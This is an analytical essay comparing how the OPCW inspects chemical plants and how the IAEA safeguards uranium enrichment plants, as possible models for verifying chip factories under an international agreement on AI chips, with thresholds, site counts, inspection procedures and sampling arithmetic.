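# OPCW industry inspections as a model for verifying chip factories, compared with IAEA enrichment safeguards

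## The chemical weapons treaty, nuclear safeguards and chip factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens part of the civilian chemical industry to international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In its annual report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declared civilian sites, and its inspectors made 200 visits to such sites that year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has a few dozen uranium enrichment plants at most under its safeguards, and it watches each of them much more closely than the OPCW watches a chemical site. The world has several hundred fabs, the factories that make computer chips.

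If governments agreed to limit or monitor the production of advanced chips, they could model their compliance inspections on those of the OPCW or the IAEA. The OPCW makes a small number of short visits across a very large industry, while the IAEA inspects a small industry in depth. Nobody has tried either approach on chip factories, so any answer about which to copy must rest partly on argument and arithmetic.

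### Four classes of chemical site

The CWC gave the OPCW two jobs. The first was to watch governments destroy the 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, which ended in July 2023 when the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The second, inspecting chemical plants, has no end date. Many chemicals that go into nerve agents or mustard gas also go into ink, plastics and shampoo, so the treaty lets companies make and use them. In return, Article VI obliges governments to declare the plants concerned and let inspectors in. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 of these industry inspections in more than 80 countries. The treaty binds 193 countries, called States Parties. Israel has signed it but is not a party, and North Korea,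 Egypt and South Sudan have not signed.

The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, ranked by how dangerous they are and how little civilian use they have. A fourth class covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but could. Outside Schedule 1, each class has two thresholds. Governments must declare sites above the first, and the OPCW may inspect sites above the second, which is usually higher. Sites above the second threshold are called "inspectable sites".

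Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few close precursors. They have a few peaceful uses. Some are cancer drugs, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, and laboratories use saxitoxin, a natural toxin, to calibrate tests for paralytic shellfish poisoning. A country may make at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year and hold at most one tonne at any time. Every declared production facility is open to inspection, however little it makes. The treaty exempts only laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

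Schedule 2 covers precursors, and some toxic chemicals, with a limited commercial market. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas and an ingredient of water-based inks. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance for Schedule 2 sites gives the declaration threshold as 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled entry (BZ, a neurotoxic agent that is also an intermediate in making medicines), 100 kilograms for the rest of part A of the list, and 1 tonne for part B, which includes thiodiglycol. The inspection thresholds are ten times higher. An ink maker that uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore be included in its government's declaration but is not subject to OPCW inspection under Schedule 2. At 12 tonnes it becomes subject to inspection, and it stays subject to it for a while even if its use then falls, because the test covers each of the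 past three years as well as plans for the next one. Schedule 2 also covers sites that only process or consume a chemical, so it is the only class here that reaches well beyond producers.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have a weapons history and that industry uses in bulk. Armies have used phosgene as a weapon, and manufacturers need it to make polycarbonate plastic. Triethanolamine is a precursor of nitrogen mustard and goes into shampoo and bubble bath. Only production counts towards the Schedule 3 thresholds. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance for Schedule 3 sites sets the declaration threshold at 30 tonnes a year of any of the seventeen listed chemicals, and the OPCW may inspect sites that produce more than 200 tonnes.

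The fourth class, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), covers plants that make discrete organic chemicals (roughly, carbon compounds with a definite formula) that are on none of the schedules. Urea, the fertiliser, is a typical product and is not itself a concern. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains that these plants are included because they are versatile and could produce toxic chemicals or precursors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government must list every site that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year. It must also list any site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. The threshold for inspection is 200 tonnes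 in both cases.

Below Schedule 1, the lowest inspection threshold is 10 kilograms and the highest is 200 tonnes, which is 20,000 times as much. The more a chemical is used for peaceful purposes, the more of it a plant may handle before inspectors can visit.

### How many sites there are

The OPCW's newest annual report gives the position at 31 December 2024. The table puts its counts beside the thresholds.

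| Class | An everyday product | Government must declare above | OPCW may inspect above | Declared sites | Inspectable sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Cancer drugs | Any production, small laboratories aside | Any declared facility | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | Water-based ink | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, by chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, by chemical | 457 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | Shampoo | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 |
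| OCPF | Urea fertiliser | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 4,441 |
| Total | | | | 5,502 | 5,072 |

OCPFs make up 88% of the inspectable sites. Because of them, the total runs to thousands and 80 countries have at least one inspectable site, although only 24 have an inspectable Schedule 2 site. The number of inspectable OCPFs has grown by less than 4% since 2015, when Gulay and Forman, in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, counted 4,278 for that year's selection. Half of the declared Schedule 2 sites fall between the two thresholds, so their governments report them but the OPCW has no routine right to visit.

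Excluding OCPFs, there are 631 inspectable sites. This is a better comparison for chip factories than the full total, since an industry of several hundred fabs would be about the same size. However, a fab itself is more like an OCPF than a Schedule 2 plant, because it matters to inspectors for what its equipment could produce, regardless of what it is currently making.

All of these counts come from governments' own declarations, some of which arrive late or contain mistakes. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 States Parties met the 31 March 2026 deadline for reporting on 2025, four fewer than a year earlier. For 2024, about 25 more filed after the deadline. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors travelled to three OCPFs in 2024 that were below the inspection threshold, and in 108 of that year's 200 inspections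 the OPCW recommended adding information to the declaration. The total is also a sum of the four classes, and some "mixed" sites belong to more than one, so the number of separate sites is probably a little lower. The orders of magnitude still hold, but a register of this kind is much less reliable than a census, and a chip agreement that relied on declarations would start with the same weakness.

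### What enrichment does, and why the IAEA safeguards it

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which can, and enrichment raises that share. Most plants do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges, connected in cascades so that each stage passes slightly more enriched gas to the next. Ordinary power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons typically use around 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. Even a plant built only to make reactor fuel therefore gives a country much of what it needs for a bomb programme. That is why countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards, which verify that nobody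 diverts nuclear material to weapons. At an enrichment plant, inspectors account for the uranium that goes in, comes out and stays inside, and they check that the cascades are not enriching beyond the declared level. Their benchmark is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a bomb could be made.

### Fabs and lithography scanners

A fab builds chips in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 millimetres across in most modern plants. Making a wafer of advanced chips takes hundreds of steps and usually some months. A lithography scanner prints the circuit patterns. It sends light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and focuses a shrunken image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, one small field at a time. Other machines then etch the pattern in or lay down new material, and the wafer returns to a scanner for the next layer.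 Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres, which lets them print much finer lines in a single pass. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV scanners commercially, and it shares the market for the most capable DUV scanners with Nikon of Japan. A scanner is huge, costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and needs regular attention from specialist engineers, so it is much easier to track than a drum of thiodiglycol.

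No treaty body keeps a register of chip factories, and the total depends on which plants are counted. A fair estimate is that several hundred make integrated circuits in volume, roughly two hundred of them on 300-millimetre wafers. Commercial databases that also include pilot lines, makers of simple components and planned plants have more than a thousand entries. Most of the industry is in China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the United States, Europe and Singapore.

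Far fewer fabs run advanced processes. If "advanced" means logic chips of what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation or newer, there are perhaps two or three dozen such fabs in 2026, in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China, Ireland, Israel and, more recently, Japan. The processors that train large AI models also need stacks of fast memory beside them, and the leading memory makers have their own EUV scanners, so an agreement that covered memory would include more plants. These figures are rough estimates, reliable only to the order of magnitude.

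Even so, they show that it is hard to choose an inspection model without also deciding which fabs an agreement would cover. An agreement limited to advanced logic chips would cover about as many sites as the IAEA has enrichment plants, while one that included every fab with a capable DUV scanner could cover as many sites as the OPCW has under its three schedules.

### What inspectors would have to confirm

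No agreement on verifying chip factories exists. Employees of AI companies brought verification into public debate with an open letter in July 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that on September 25 the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

This account of what the parties would want to know is an informed guess based on how chips are made. They would want to know that the declared scanners are where they should be. Each fab would list its scanners by serial number, and an inspector would check the list against the machines on the floor. A scanner that has left the building without explanation might be on its way to an undeclared plant. This job resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material more than anything in the chemical regime, but counting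 a fab's dozens of scanners is much easier than weighing an enrichment plant's tonnes of gas.

Inspectors would also want to know that a fab's output matches its declarations. This is close to what the OPCW does at a chemical plant, where inspectors check that a site's records agree with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production. At a fab, they would need to check both the number of wafers and the kind of chip on them. A wafer holds about sixty of the largest AI processors before defects, so a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month and hides 1% of them could make about 12,000 undeclared processors a month. Undeclared sarin is itself a violation, whereas an AI processor is a legal product and would break an agreement only if it exceeded a limit on number or type that the parties had written down beforehand.

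Finally, they would want to know that no undeclared fab exists, which visits to declared fabs cannot establish. To address this problem, the CWC allows one State Party to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another, declared or not. No State Party has requested one in almost thirty years.

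## The case for copying the OPCW's industry inspections

The argument for copying the OPCW starts with the similarities between fabs and chemical plants. Private companies own most of both, whereas governments own or closely control most enrichment plants. Nearly everything that fabs and chemical plants make is legal and useful, and both depend on process secrets. A contract chipmaker, which makes chips designed by other firms, also holds the secrets of customers who compete with one another. A supporter of the OPCW model would say that the hard part of a chip agreement is getting foreign inspectors into several hundred such businesses, and that the chemical treaty is the best existing example of how to do it.

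The OPCW has been inspecting chemical plants for decades. India, which has a large chemical industry, received 383 industry inspections between 1997 and June 2024, with at most 27 in a single year, according to *Verification*, by India's National Authority. (A National Authority is the office that each government sets up to deal with the OPCW.) Of these inspections, 217 were at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The visits have clearly become routine, though the record doesn't prove that companies welcome them, because Indian law makes it an offence to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection.

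### One visit, from notice to final report

An OCPF inspection is the best example because OCPFs are the class of site most like a fab. The OPCW notifies the government at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. The notice names the site, the inspectors and the type of inspection, and the government has one hour to acknowledge it. In Britain, officials telephone the company at once and confirm in writing, according to the UK government's guide for companies. In India, an advance party of escort officers goes to the plant to help its staff prepare.

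A team usually has two to four inspectors. The British government sends its own people to accompany them, normally two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down, its chemical defence laboratory. They meet the inspectors at one of six designated airports and check their passports and equipment, which travels in sealed bags. They also check the mandate, a document from the OPCW's Director-General that sets out what the team has come to verify. The government must get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival in the country.

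The inspectors know little about the plant at this point. An OCPF declaration gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants on it and a broad range for its tonnage. The company therefore starts by briefing the inspectors. The treaty limits this briefing to three hours, and in Britain it usually takes about one. The OPCW recommends that the briefing cover the layout of the site, the types of chemicals and reactions, whether the equipment is dedicated to one process or multipurpose, and what the vessels are made of. The type of equipment and the vessel material affect how easily someone could use the plant to make weapons, since many chemical agents and their precursors corrode ordinary steel.

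Next, the inspectors may take a short tour before they agree a plan with their hosts and inspect the site. They typically ask to see the production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and any disused plant. They also look at the first-aid room, where an unusual stock of antidotes could be a clue. They may watch staff carry out an operation but may not run equipment themselves. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an Indian National Authority training manual for escort officers, describes an OCPF visit as "usually in the nature of a site tour".

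At an OCPF, the team then checks the declaration for the previous calendar year against production logs and the company's accounting system to confirm the total tonnage. It also asks for a complete list of the chemicals on site, to look for any that the company should have declared. Sites that handle scheduled chemicals face a more demanding check, in which inspectors draw up a mass balance covering one to three years or more. The amounts that came in, were processed, left the site and went to waste have to add up. Inspectors occasionally ask for samples at these sites too.

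The team gives its hosts written preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The company and the government read a draft, correct mistakes and point out sensitive business information before the team leader and a government representative sign the document. Before the inspectors leave a British plant, officials check that they have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. The inspectors have ten days to write a final report. The government can add comments, and the report goes to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The whole process takes about five weeks from the first notice, but the inspectors are at the plant for only a day or two.

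This sequence would need little change for a fab. The company could explain its layout and product lines in a morning, walk the inspectors past its scanners for the serial-number check, and then open its production database for the past year. Fabs process wafers in cleanrooms, where a little dust can ruin a chip. The treaty's Verification Annex already requires inspectors to follow a site's own regulations "for the protection of controlled environments".

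### Notice, length and standing agreements

Inspection terms get stricter as the chemicals get more dangerous. The table follows Parts VI to IX of the Verification Annex. The notice periods and length rule for Schedule 1 inspections come from the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* (2021).

| Class | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Standing facility agreement |
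|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before arrival in the country (72 hours for a first inspection) | Set by the facility agreement | Required |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the plant | 96 hours | Required, unless the government and the OPCW agree to do without one |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before arrival at the plant | 24 hours | Only if the government asks for one |
| OCPF | 120 hours before arrival at the plant | 24 hours | Only if the government asks for one |

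A facility agreement is a standing arrangement between a government and the OPCW about how inspections will run at one site. The model text for Schedule 1 sites, in the US government's *Facility Agreements*, sets how often and how intensively the OPCW will inspect and leaves a blank for the maximum number of inspectors. At a Schedule 2 site, the government and the OPCW have 90 days after the first inspection to conclude a facility agreement.

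The time limits exclude the briefings before and after the inspection, and the two sides can agree to extend the limits. But much of a 24-hour inspection may pass overnight, because inspectors try to keep to the plant's normal hours even though they could ask to work around the clock.

These gradations are a large part of the OPCW model's appeal to its supporters. The OPCW can cover so many OCPFs partly because it does not have to negotiate a separate agreement for each. A chip agreement could likewise reserve long visits and written facility agreements for the most advanced fabs, with one-day inspections for older ones.

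### How the rules protect secrets

"Managed access" is the treaty's term for the ways a site may shield sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons. Negotiators wrote the detailed rules for challenge inspections, but governments may also use them at OCPFs. Staff can clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit a chemical test to whether listed chemicals are present, so that the inspectors learn nothing else about the product. They can also offer "random selective access", under which the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings, or of documents in a filing cabinet, and see only those. Because the inspectors choose, the company cannot count on keeping them out of a particular room.

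In return, the government must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it shields has no forbidden use. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The UK government tells companies to use shielding sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more questions.

Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record what they learn by chance. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job. A plant can keep sensitive plans and photographs locked up on its own premises. If the Director-General has sufficient indication of a leak, he must investigate it, and he can punish the staff responsible. In serious cases, he can waive their immunity from prosecution. However, the annex states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality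 by its staff, so a company could not claim compensation from it. This would probably trouble chipmakers more than most chemical companies, because chipmakers spend billions of dollars developing each new manufacturing process.

The host government's escorts also help protect the plant's confidential information. India's National Authority lists this among its escorts' key functions. Escorts may watch everything the inspectors do. Inspectors can interview staff only in the presence of government representatives, who may object to a question as irrelevant. The inspectors can then insist on a written reply and note any refusal in their report.

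Governments can also reject individual inspectors without giving a reason, but only before they receive notice of a visit. An agreement between the United States and China would almost certainly need a similar rule, because each would worry that the other's inspectors were there to learn how its fabs work.

Some of this would transfer easily to fabs. A scanner's serial number reveals little, and a company could cover the rest of the machine. Output is harder to verify, because chipmakers closely guard how many wafers they process and what share of the chips work. The chemical treaty partly solves this problem by using ranges. An OCPF reports its yearly production as under 1,000 tonnes, between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. But a fab that declared only a range of 10,000 to 50,000 wafers a month could hide thousands of them without making a false declaration. Inspectors would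 have to see the exact figures on site without taking them away.

Inspectors would also need a way to tell what kind of chip is on a wafer without learning its design. The parties to a chip agreement would have to settle on an equivalent of the yes-or-no test used in chemical inspections, and chipmakers would have to trust it.

### How the chemical industry came to accept inspections

Governments negotiated the CWC in Geneva through the 1980s and finished the text in 1992. Chemical companies had reason to fear the treaty, since it would bring foreign inspectors into their plants, but they also had reasons to help. During the 1980s, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and Western firms had supplied some of the precursors. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984, and the industry's reputation was poor. Companies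 could distance themselves from chemical weapons by supporting a ban.

Trade associations such as the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States and CEFIC in Europe advised the negotiators on what a plant could reasonably show an inspector and how to protect its secrets. In September 1989, the Australian government brought officials and industry representatives from dozens of countries together in Canberra, and the industry publicly backed a global ban. Governments continued to consult the industry when they turned the treaty into national law. The UK government describes "intensive consultations" with the chemical industry before the treaty took effect.

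Governments also tested the draft rules at working chemical plants. From about 1988, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than a dozen other countries held trial inspections, usually on their own territory with their own officials acting as inspectors. The trials gave negotiators evidence about how long a visit takes, how much inspectors can learn from records and where a company's secrets are most exposed. Some chemical companies had therefore hosted a trial inspection before they were required to accept real ones. Britain also ran practice challenge inspections at military sites, which did much to shape the idea of managed access.

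The treaty's final text gave the industry time to adjust. Inspections of OCPFs began only in the fourth year after the treaty took effect, and India's first came in 2003. The treaty also gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Starting three years after it took effect, member countries could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another, so a manufacturer whose government stayed out would lose customers. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied the US Senate to approve the treaty, and the Senate did so in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

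Negotiators of a chip agreement could copy much of the OPCW's system. Trial inspections at a few willing fabs would be cheap and would not require a treaty. Restricting trade with countries outside the agreement might work even better for chips than it did for chemicals, because those countries could lose access to ASML's EUV scanners.

Chipmakers would have different motives, though. The CWC banned weapons that chemical companies did not sell and left their ordinary business alone. An agreement to limit AI chips would restrict one of advanced fabs' most profitable products. Companies might tolerate inspectors who confirm that they are doing nothing wrong but still fight inspectors who enforce a cap on their sales. The chemical precedent is therefore stronger for an agreement that only monitors production than for one that limits it.

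### What writers on AI governance take from the OPCW

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the OPCW and the IAEA alongside three other arrangements: the START treaties on nuclear arms, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention. Its main lesson is that an AI agreement will need strong verification. Wasil and colleagues count the OPCW's inspection powers as vital to its success, and they suggest copying its practice of rewarding members with support for the peaceful uses of chemistry. But they note that neither the OPCW nor the IAEA can force a country to comply and that both have to refer serious violations elsewhere, as the OPCW's long dispute with Syria over Syrian use of chemical weapons showed.

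Wasil and colleagues' account of biological weapons helps the case for the OPCW model most. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by running a secret weapons programme, with more than 50,000 employees, until defectors exposed it. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add verification, arguing that a cheat could still hide work in undeclared facilities. Wasil and colleagues also cite US concern about proprietary information. A verification scheme can evidently fail both because it is too weak and because it exposes too much, but the chemical treaty's negotiators found terms that governments and industry could accept. Wasil and colleagues say that the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections played a crucial role in its effectiveness, but no country has ever requested one, so any effect must have come through deterrence.

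*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) outlines a proposal closer to fabs. Its "Compute Pause Button" is a group of controls that would let governments stop anyone from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power. An international body would track critical chipmaking equipment and components, and would coordinate declarations, inspections and reporting for toolmakers, component makers and advanced fabs. A registry of how many high-performance chips each manufacturer makes and sells would serve much the same purpose as the OPCW's declarations.

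Neither paper argues for using OPCW-style inspections rather than enrichment safeguards at fabs. Wasil and colleagues do not discuss fabs. They treat the OPCW and the IAEA as separate case studies and mention that the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose inspecting fabs, but they name both the IAEA and the OPCW as possible models for the new body without choosing between them. The case for the OPCW model therefore has to rest on the OPCW's record with chemical plants and on reasoning about how fabs resemble those plants.

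### The objection that the visits are too light

A sceptic can answer that the chemical industry's consent proves little, because negotiators won it by keeping inspections light. The rules for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs support this. Sites get five days' notice, inspectors have one day, and they see records only if the inspected government agrees that this will help. If chip inspectors needed more than that, these sites would not prove that an industry would tolerate it.

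Schedule 2 sites are better evidence of what private companies will accept. Inspectors can arrive with 48 hours' notice and stay for four days, and the treaty obliges the government to provide the records they need to check production and rule out diversion. Companies have accepted these terms at the 229 sites currently inspectable under Schedule 2. Operators of Schedule 1 facilities also accept monitoring instruments on site, but there are only 28 of these facilities, and governments run many of them for defence research, so they are weaker evidence.

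Light visits might also miss less at a fab than at a chemical plant. Five days' notice may give a chemical plant enough time to clean out a reactor and remove a batch of chemicals, but it doesn't give a fab enough time to hide an EUV scanner from an inspector's count. A scanner weighs well over 100 tonnes and takes weeks to dismantle and move.

Wafers are much easier to hide. A standard carrier holds 25 of them, enough for some 1,500 of the largest AI processors, and one person can lift it. A fab with five days' warning could move many carriers. To check output, inspectors would have to compare production records with deliveries of blank wafers and shipments of finished ones. They could not do that if the host government decided which records they saw.

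Although a fab is most like an OCPF, a chip agreement would do better to borrow the Schedule 2 terms: two days' notice, up to four days on site, a written agreement for each fab and a duty to open the records. These terms are stricter than those for most chemical plants, but the OPCW already applies them to about as many sites as there are large modern fabs.

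## The case for copying IAEA safeguards at enrichment plants

Two days' notice and four days on site limit what inspectors may do, but a government relying on a chip agreement would also want to know how large a violation they could detect, how soon, and with what probability. The IAEA plans its inspections around figures for all three. The CWC's Verification Annex sets thresholds, notice periods and time limits for industry inspections, but it sets no quantity of nerve agent that inspectors must be able to detect, no deadline for detecting it and no required probability of detection. The OPCW may have its own planning figures, but the treaty doesn't require it to meet any.

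The OPCW's failure to specify what its inspections would detect may be tolerable for chemical weapons. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to affect a war, so a small violation at one plant matters less than a large programme, which is harder to hide. With uranium, diverting enough for a single bomb would be a disaster. The case for the IAEA model is that an agreement should specify what its inspections would detect wherever a small diversion matters that much. Whether this applies to chip factories depends mainly on whether a small diversion of chips would be as serious.

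### How much and how soon

The IAEA measures amounts of nuclear material in significant quantities. Its safeguards glossary sets one significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. These amounts are larger than the minimum needed for an explosion because they allow for processing losses. A standard cylinder of reactor-grade product holds about 2.3 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which at 5% enrichment is roughly one significant quantity.

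"How soon" depends on the conversion time, the time a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for highly enriched uranium compounds, and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that the country has already built and tested every facility it needs and has assembled the rest of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* adds the assumption that the diversion is one step in a plan to finish at least one bomb before anyone notices.

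The IAEA uses these times to set its timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors must check. The goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month.

The IAEA has missed that goal in Iran. It stopped its inspections there in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. On 30 July the IAEA wrote to Iran that verification of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue against the one-month goal. The IAEA (2026) repeated the point in February. In June, Reuters (2026) reported that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In September, a joint statement to the IAEA's board complained that Iran had again disregarded the board's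 concerns (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

The goal did not get inspectors back in, but it gave the IAEA a date after which Iran was late, so nobody had to argue about whether six weeks was too long. The CWC has no such standard for ordinary chemical plants, so a plant that inspectors have not seen for ten years is not overdue.

### Balancing the books

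Once a year the operator of an enrichment plant takes stock, and inspectors verify the result. The calculation is the same one a shopkeeper would use:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 1,000 tonnes, ships 990 and finishes with 109 has 1 tonne unaccounted for. This doesn't prove theft, because uranium collects in pipes and every weighing and laboratory test has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% (one standard deviation) for enrichment plants. That is 2 tonnes on this plant's receipts, so the missing tonne is within the expected uncertainty.

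Inspectors also balance the uranium-235 separately, which causes problems at large plants. Goldston, Walker and Glaser use a reference plant with a yearly capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work, the usual measure of how much enriching a plant can do. By rough arithmetic, this plant would take in about 5,200 tonnes of natural uranium a year to make 5% fuel. That uranium contains some 37 tonnes of uranium-235, and 0.2% of that is 74 kilograms, almost exactly one significant quantity.

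If the IAEA sets its alarm so that a plant where nothing has been stolen triggers it in only one year out of a hundred, a thief who removed one significant quantity from the reference plant over a year would trigger it about one time in ten. Material accounting alone therefore cannot meet the IAEA's goal at a plant of this size.

A thief can also take the material and leave the records unchanged. The cylinder is still full on paper and the accounts still balance, so measuring the cylinder is the only way to discover the theft.

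### Choosing which cylinders to measure

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose at random, and a standard formula gives the number. Say a plant has N cylinders and a cheat has falsified d of them. If inspectors measure n cylinders, each falsified one has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, and the chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the risk of failure that the inspectors will accept, and solving for n gives:

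n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

With 200 cylinders, 5 of them falsified, and a 10% risk of missing all five, n comes to 73.8, which the IAEA would round up to 74. (The exact probability of missing all five is then 9.6%, so the approximation errs slightly on the safe side.)

Inspectors don't know how many cylinders a cheat has falsified, so they calculate the smallest number that would yield one significant quantity by dividing that quantity by the average contents of a cylinder and rounding up. That number is about one for full cylinders of 5% product and about three for depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment. The table shows how many of 200 cylinders inspectors would sample at the IAEA's three common levels of detection probability.

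| Falsified cylinders | 20% chance of detection | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 3 | 15 | 42 | 108 |
| 5 | 9 | 26 | 74 |

Raising the chance of detecting cheating from 50% to 90% nearly triples the inspectors' work when a cheat needs five cylinders. If a cheat needs only one, inspectors must measure almost all the cylinders to reach 90%. Supporters of the IAEA model want governments to make such choices openly, knowing how much work each option requires.

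The formula assumes that measuring a falsified cylinder exposes it. A scale will reveal an empty cylinder, but a crude instrument might miss 2% taken from each of fifty cylinders. The IAEA therefore splits its sample, using quick methods on most items and slower, more precise ones on the rest. The chance of detection is the chance of picking a falsified cylinder multiplied by the chance of recognising it. Outsiders cannot easily check how close the IAEA comes to its targets in a given country, because its annual inspection plans are internal documents.

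### Extra checks at centrifuge plants

Accounting and sampling start from cylinders that the operator has declared. But an operator could also bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the normal level and remove it, or rearrange the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* lists both among the activities that inspectors must detect in time.

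IAEA inspectors can check an enrichment plant against its declared design before builders pour the concrete, and they keep checking for as long as the plant exists. Once it is running, they verify its stock of nuclear material every year. In between, they usually visit monthly, or several times a year at random and without warning. Stopping a centrifuge plant is uneconomic, so during the annual check inspectors may watch staff replace the connected cylinders with ones the inspectors have already verified. The operator has to make all deliveries and shipments available for checking, and inspectors aim to verify a random sample of at least 20% of the flow.

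Some plants use a "mailbox" to make cheating harder. The operator records each change in stock soon after it happens, in a form that nobody can withdraw, and keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time. Inspectors who arrive unannounced can then compare the cylinder with a declaration made before the operator knew they were coming.

At plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less, inspectors visit the cascade halls, which hold the centrifuges, under rules for "limited frequency unannounced access". They look for new pipes, extra valves and points where someone could draw off gas. They can also measure enrichment from outside the equipment with portable instruments and take environmental samples, a method the IAEA has used since 1996. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles it picks up, each perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre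 across. Even a single particle of highly enriched uranium would be hard to explain at a plant with a declared limit of 5%.

The IAEA ordinarily gives enrichment plants a week's notice, longer than the five days the OPCW gives an ordinary chemical plant. The IAEA's system is still stricter because it has the right to make some inspections without notice.

Even so, a monthly visit could be too late. Goldston and colleagues calculate that their reference plant could produce 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month if its operator saved ten days' output of uranium enriched to 5% and then reconfigured one-eighth of the plant. They therefore recommend unattended instruments that alert the IAEA quickly, so that inspectors can follow up.

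The way enrichment companies protect their secrets may be the most relevant part of this for chipmakers. A leaked centrifuge design could help another country make a bomb, yet operators let inspectors into the centrifuge halls without advance notice. The IAEA suggests fixed routes that let inspectors see the pipework but not the sensitive technology, with covers over anything sensitive that would still be visible from the route. Sensitive design documents can stay on site under both an IAEA seal and a government seal. A fab could use the same arrangements, though private chipmakers may be less willing to accept them than state-controlled enrichment companies.

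### Counting scanners

Lithography scanners suit this method better than uranium does. The IAEA distinguishes between material in bulk, such as gas, and separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Items can be counted without measurement error, so the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. The number of scanners at a fab should equal the number at the last count, plus deliveries, minus removals. Inspectors could check the deliveries against the manufacturer's records. ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV scanners, so a government that wanted to hide one would need to falsify the records of a Dutch company as well as its own.

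If the world had 300 EUV scanners, which is about the right order of magnitude, inspectors using the sampling formula would have to check 270 of them for a 90% chance of noticing that one was missing. They might as well count them all, which is realistic because the machines are in a few dozen advanced fabs.

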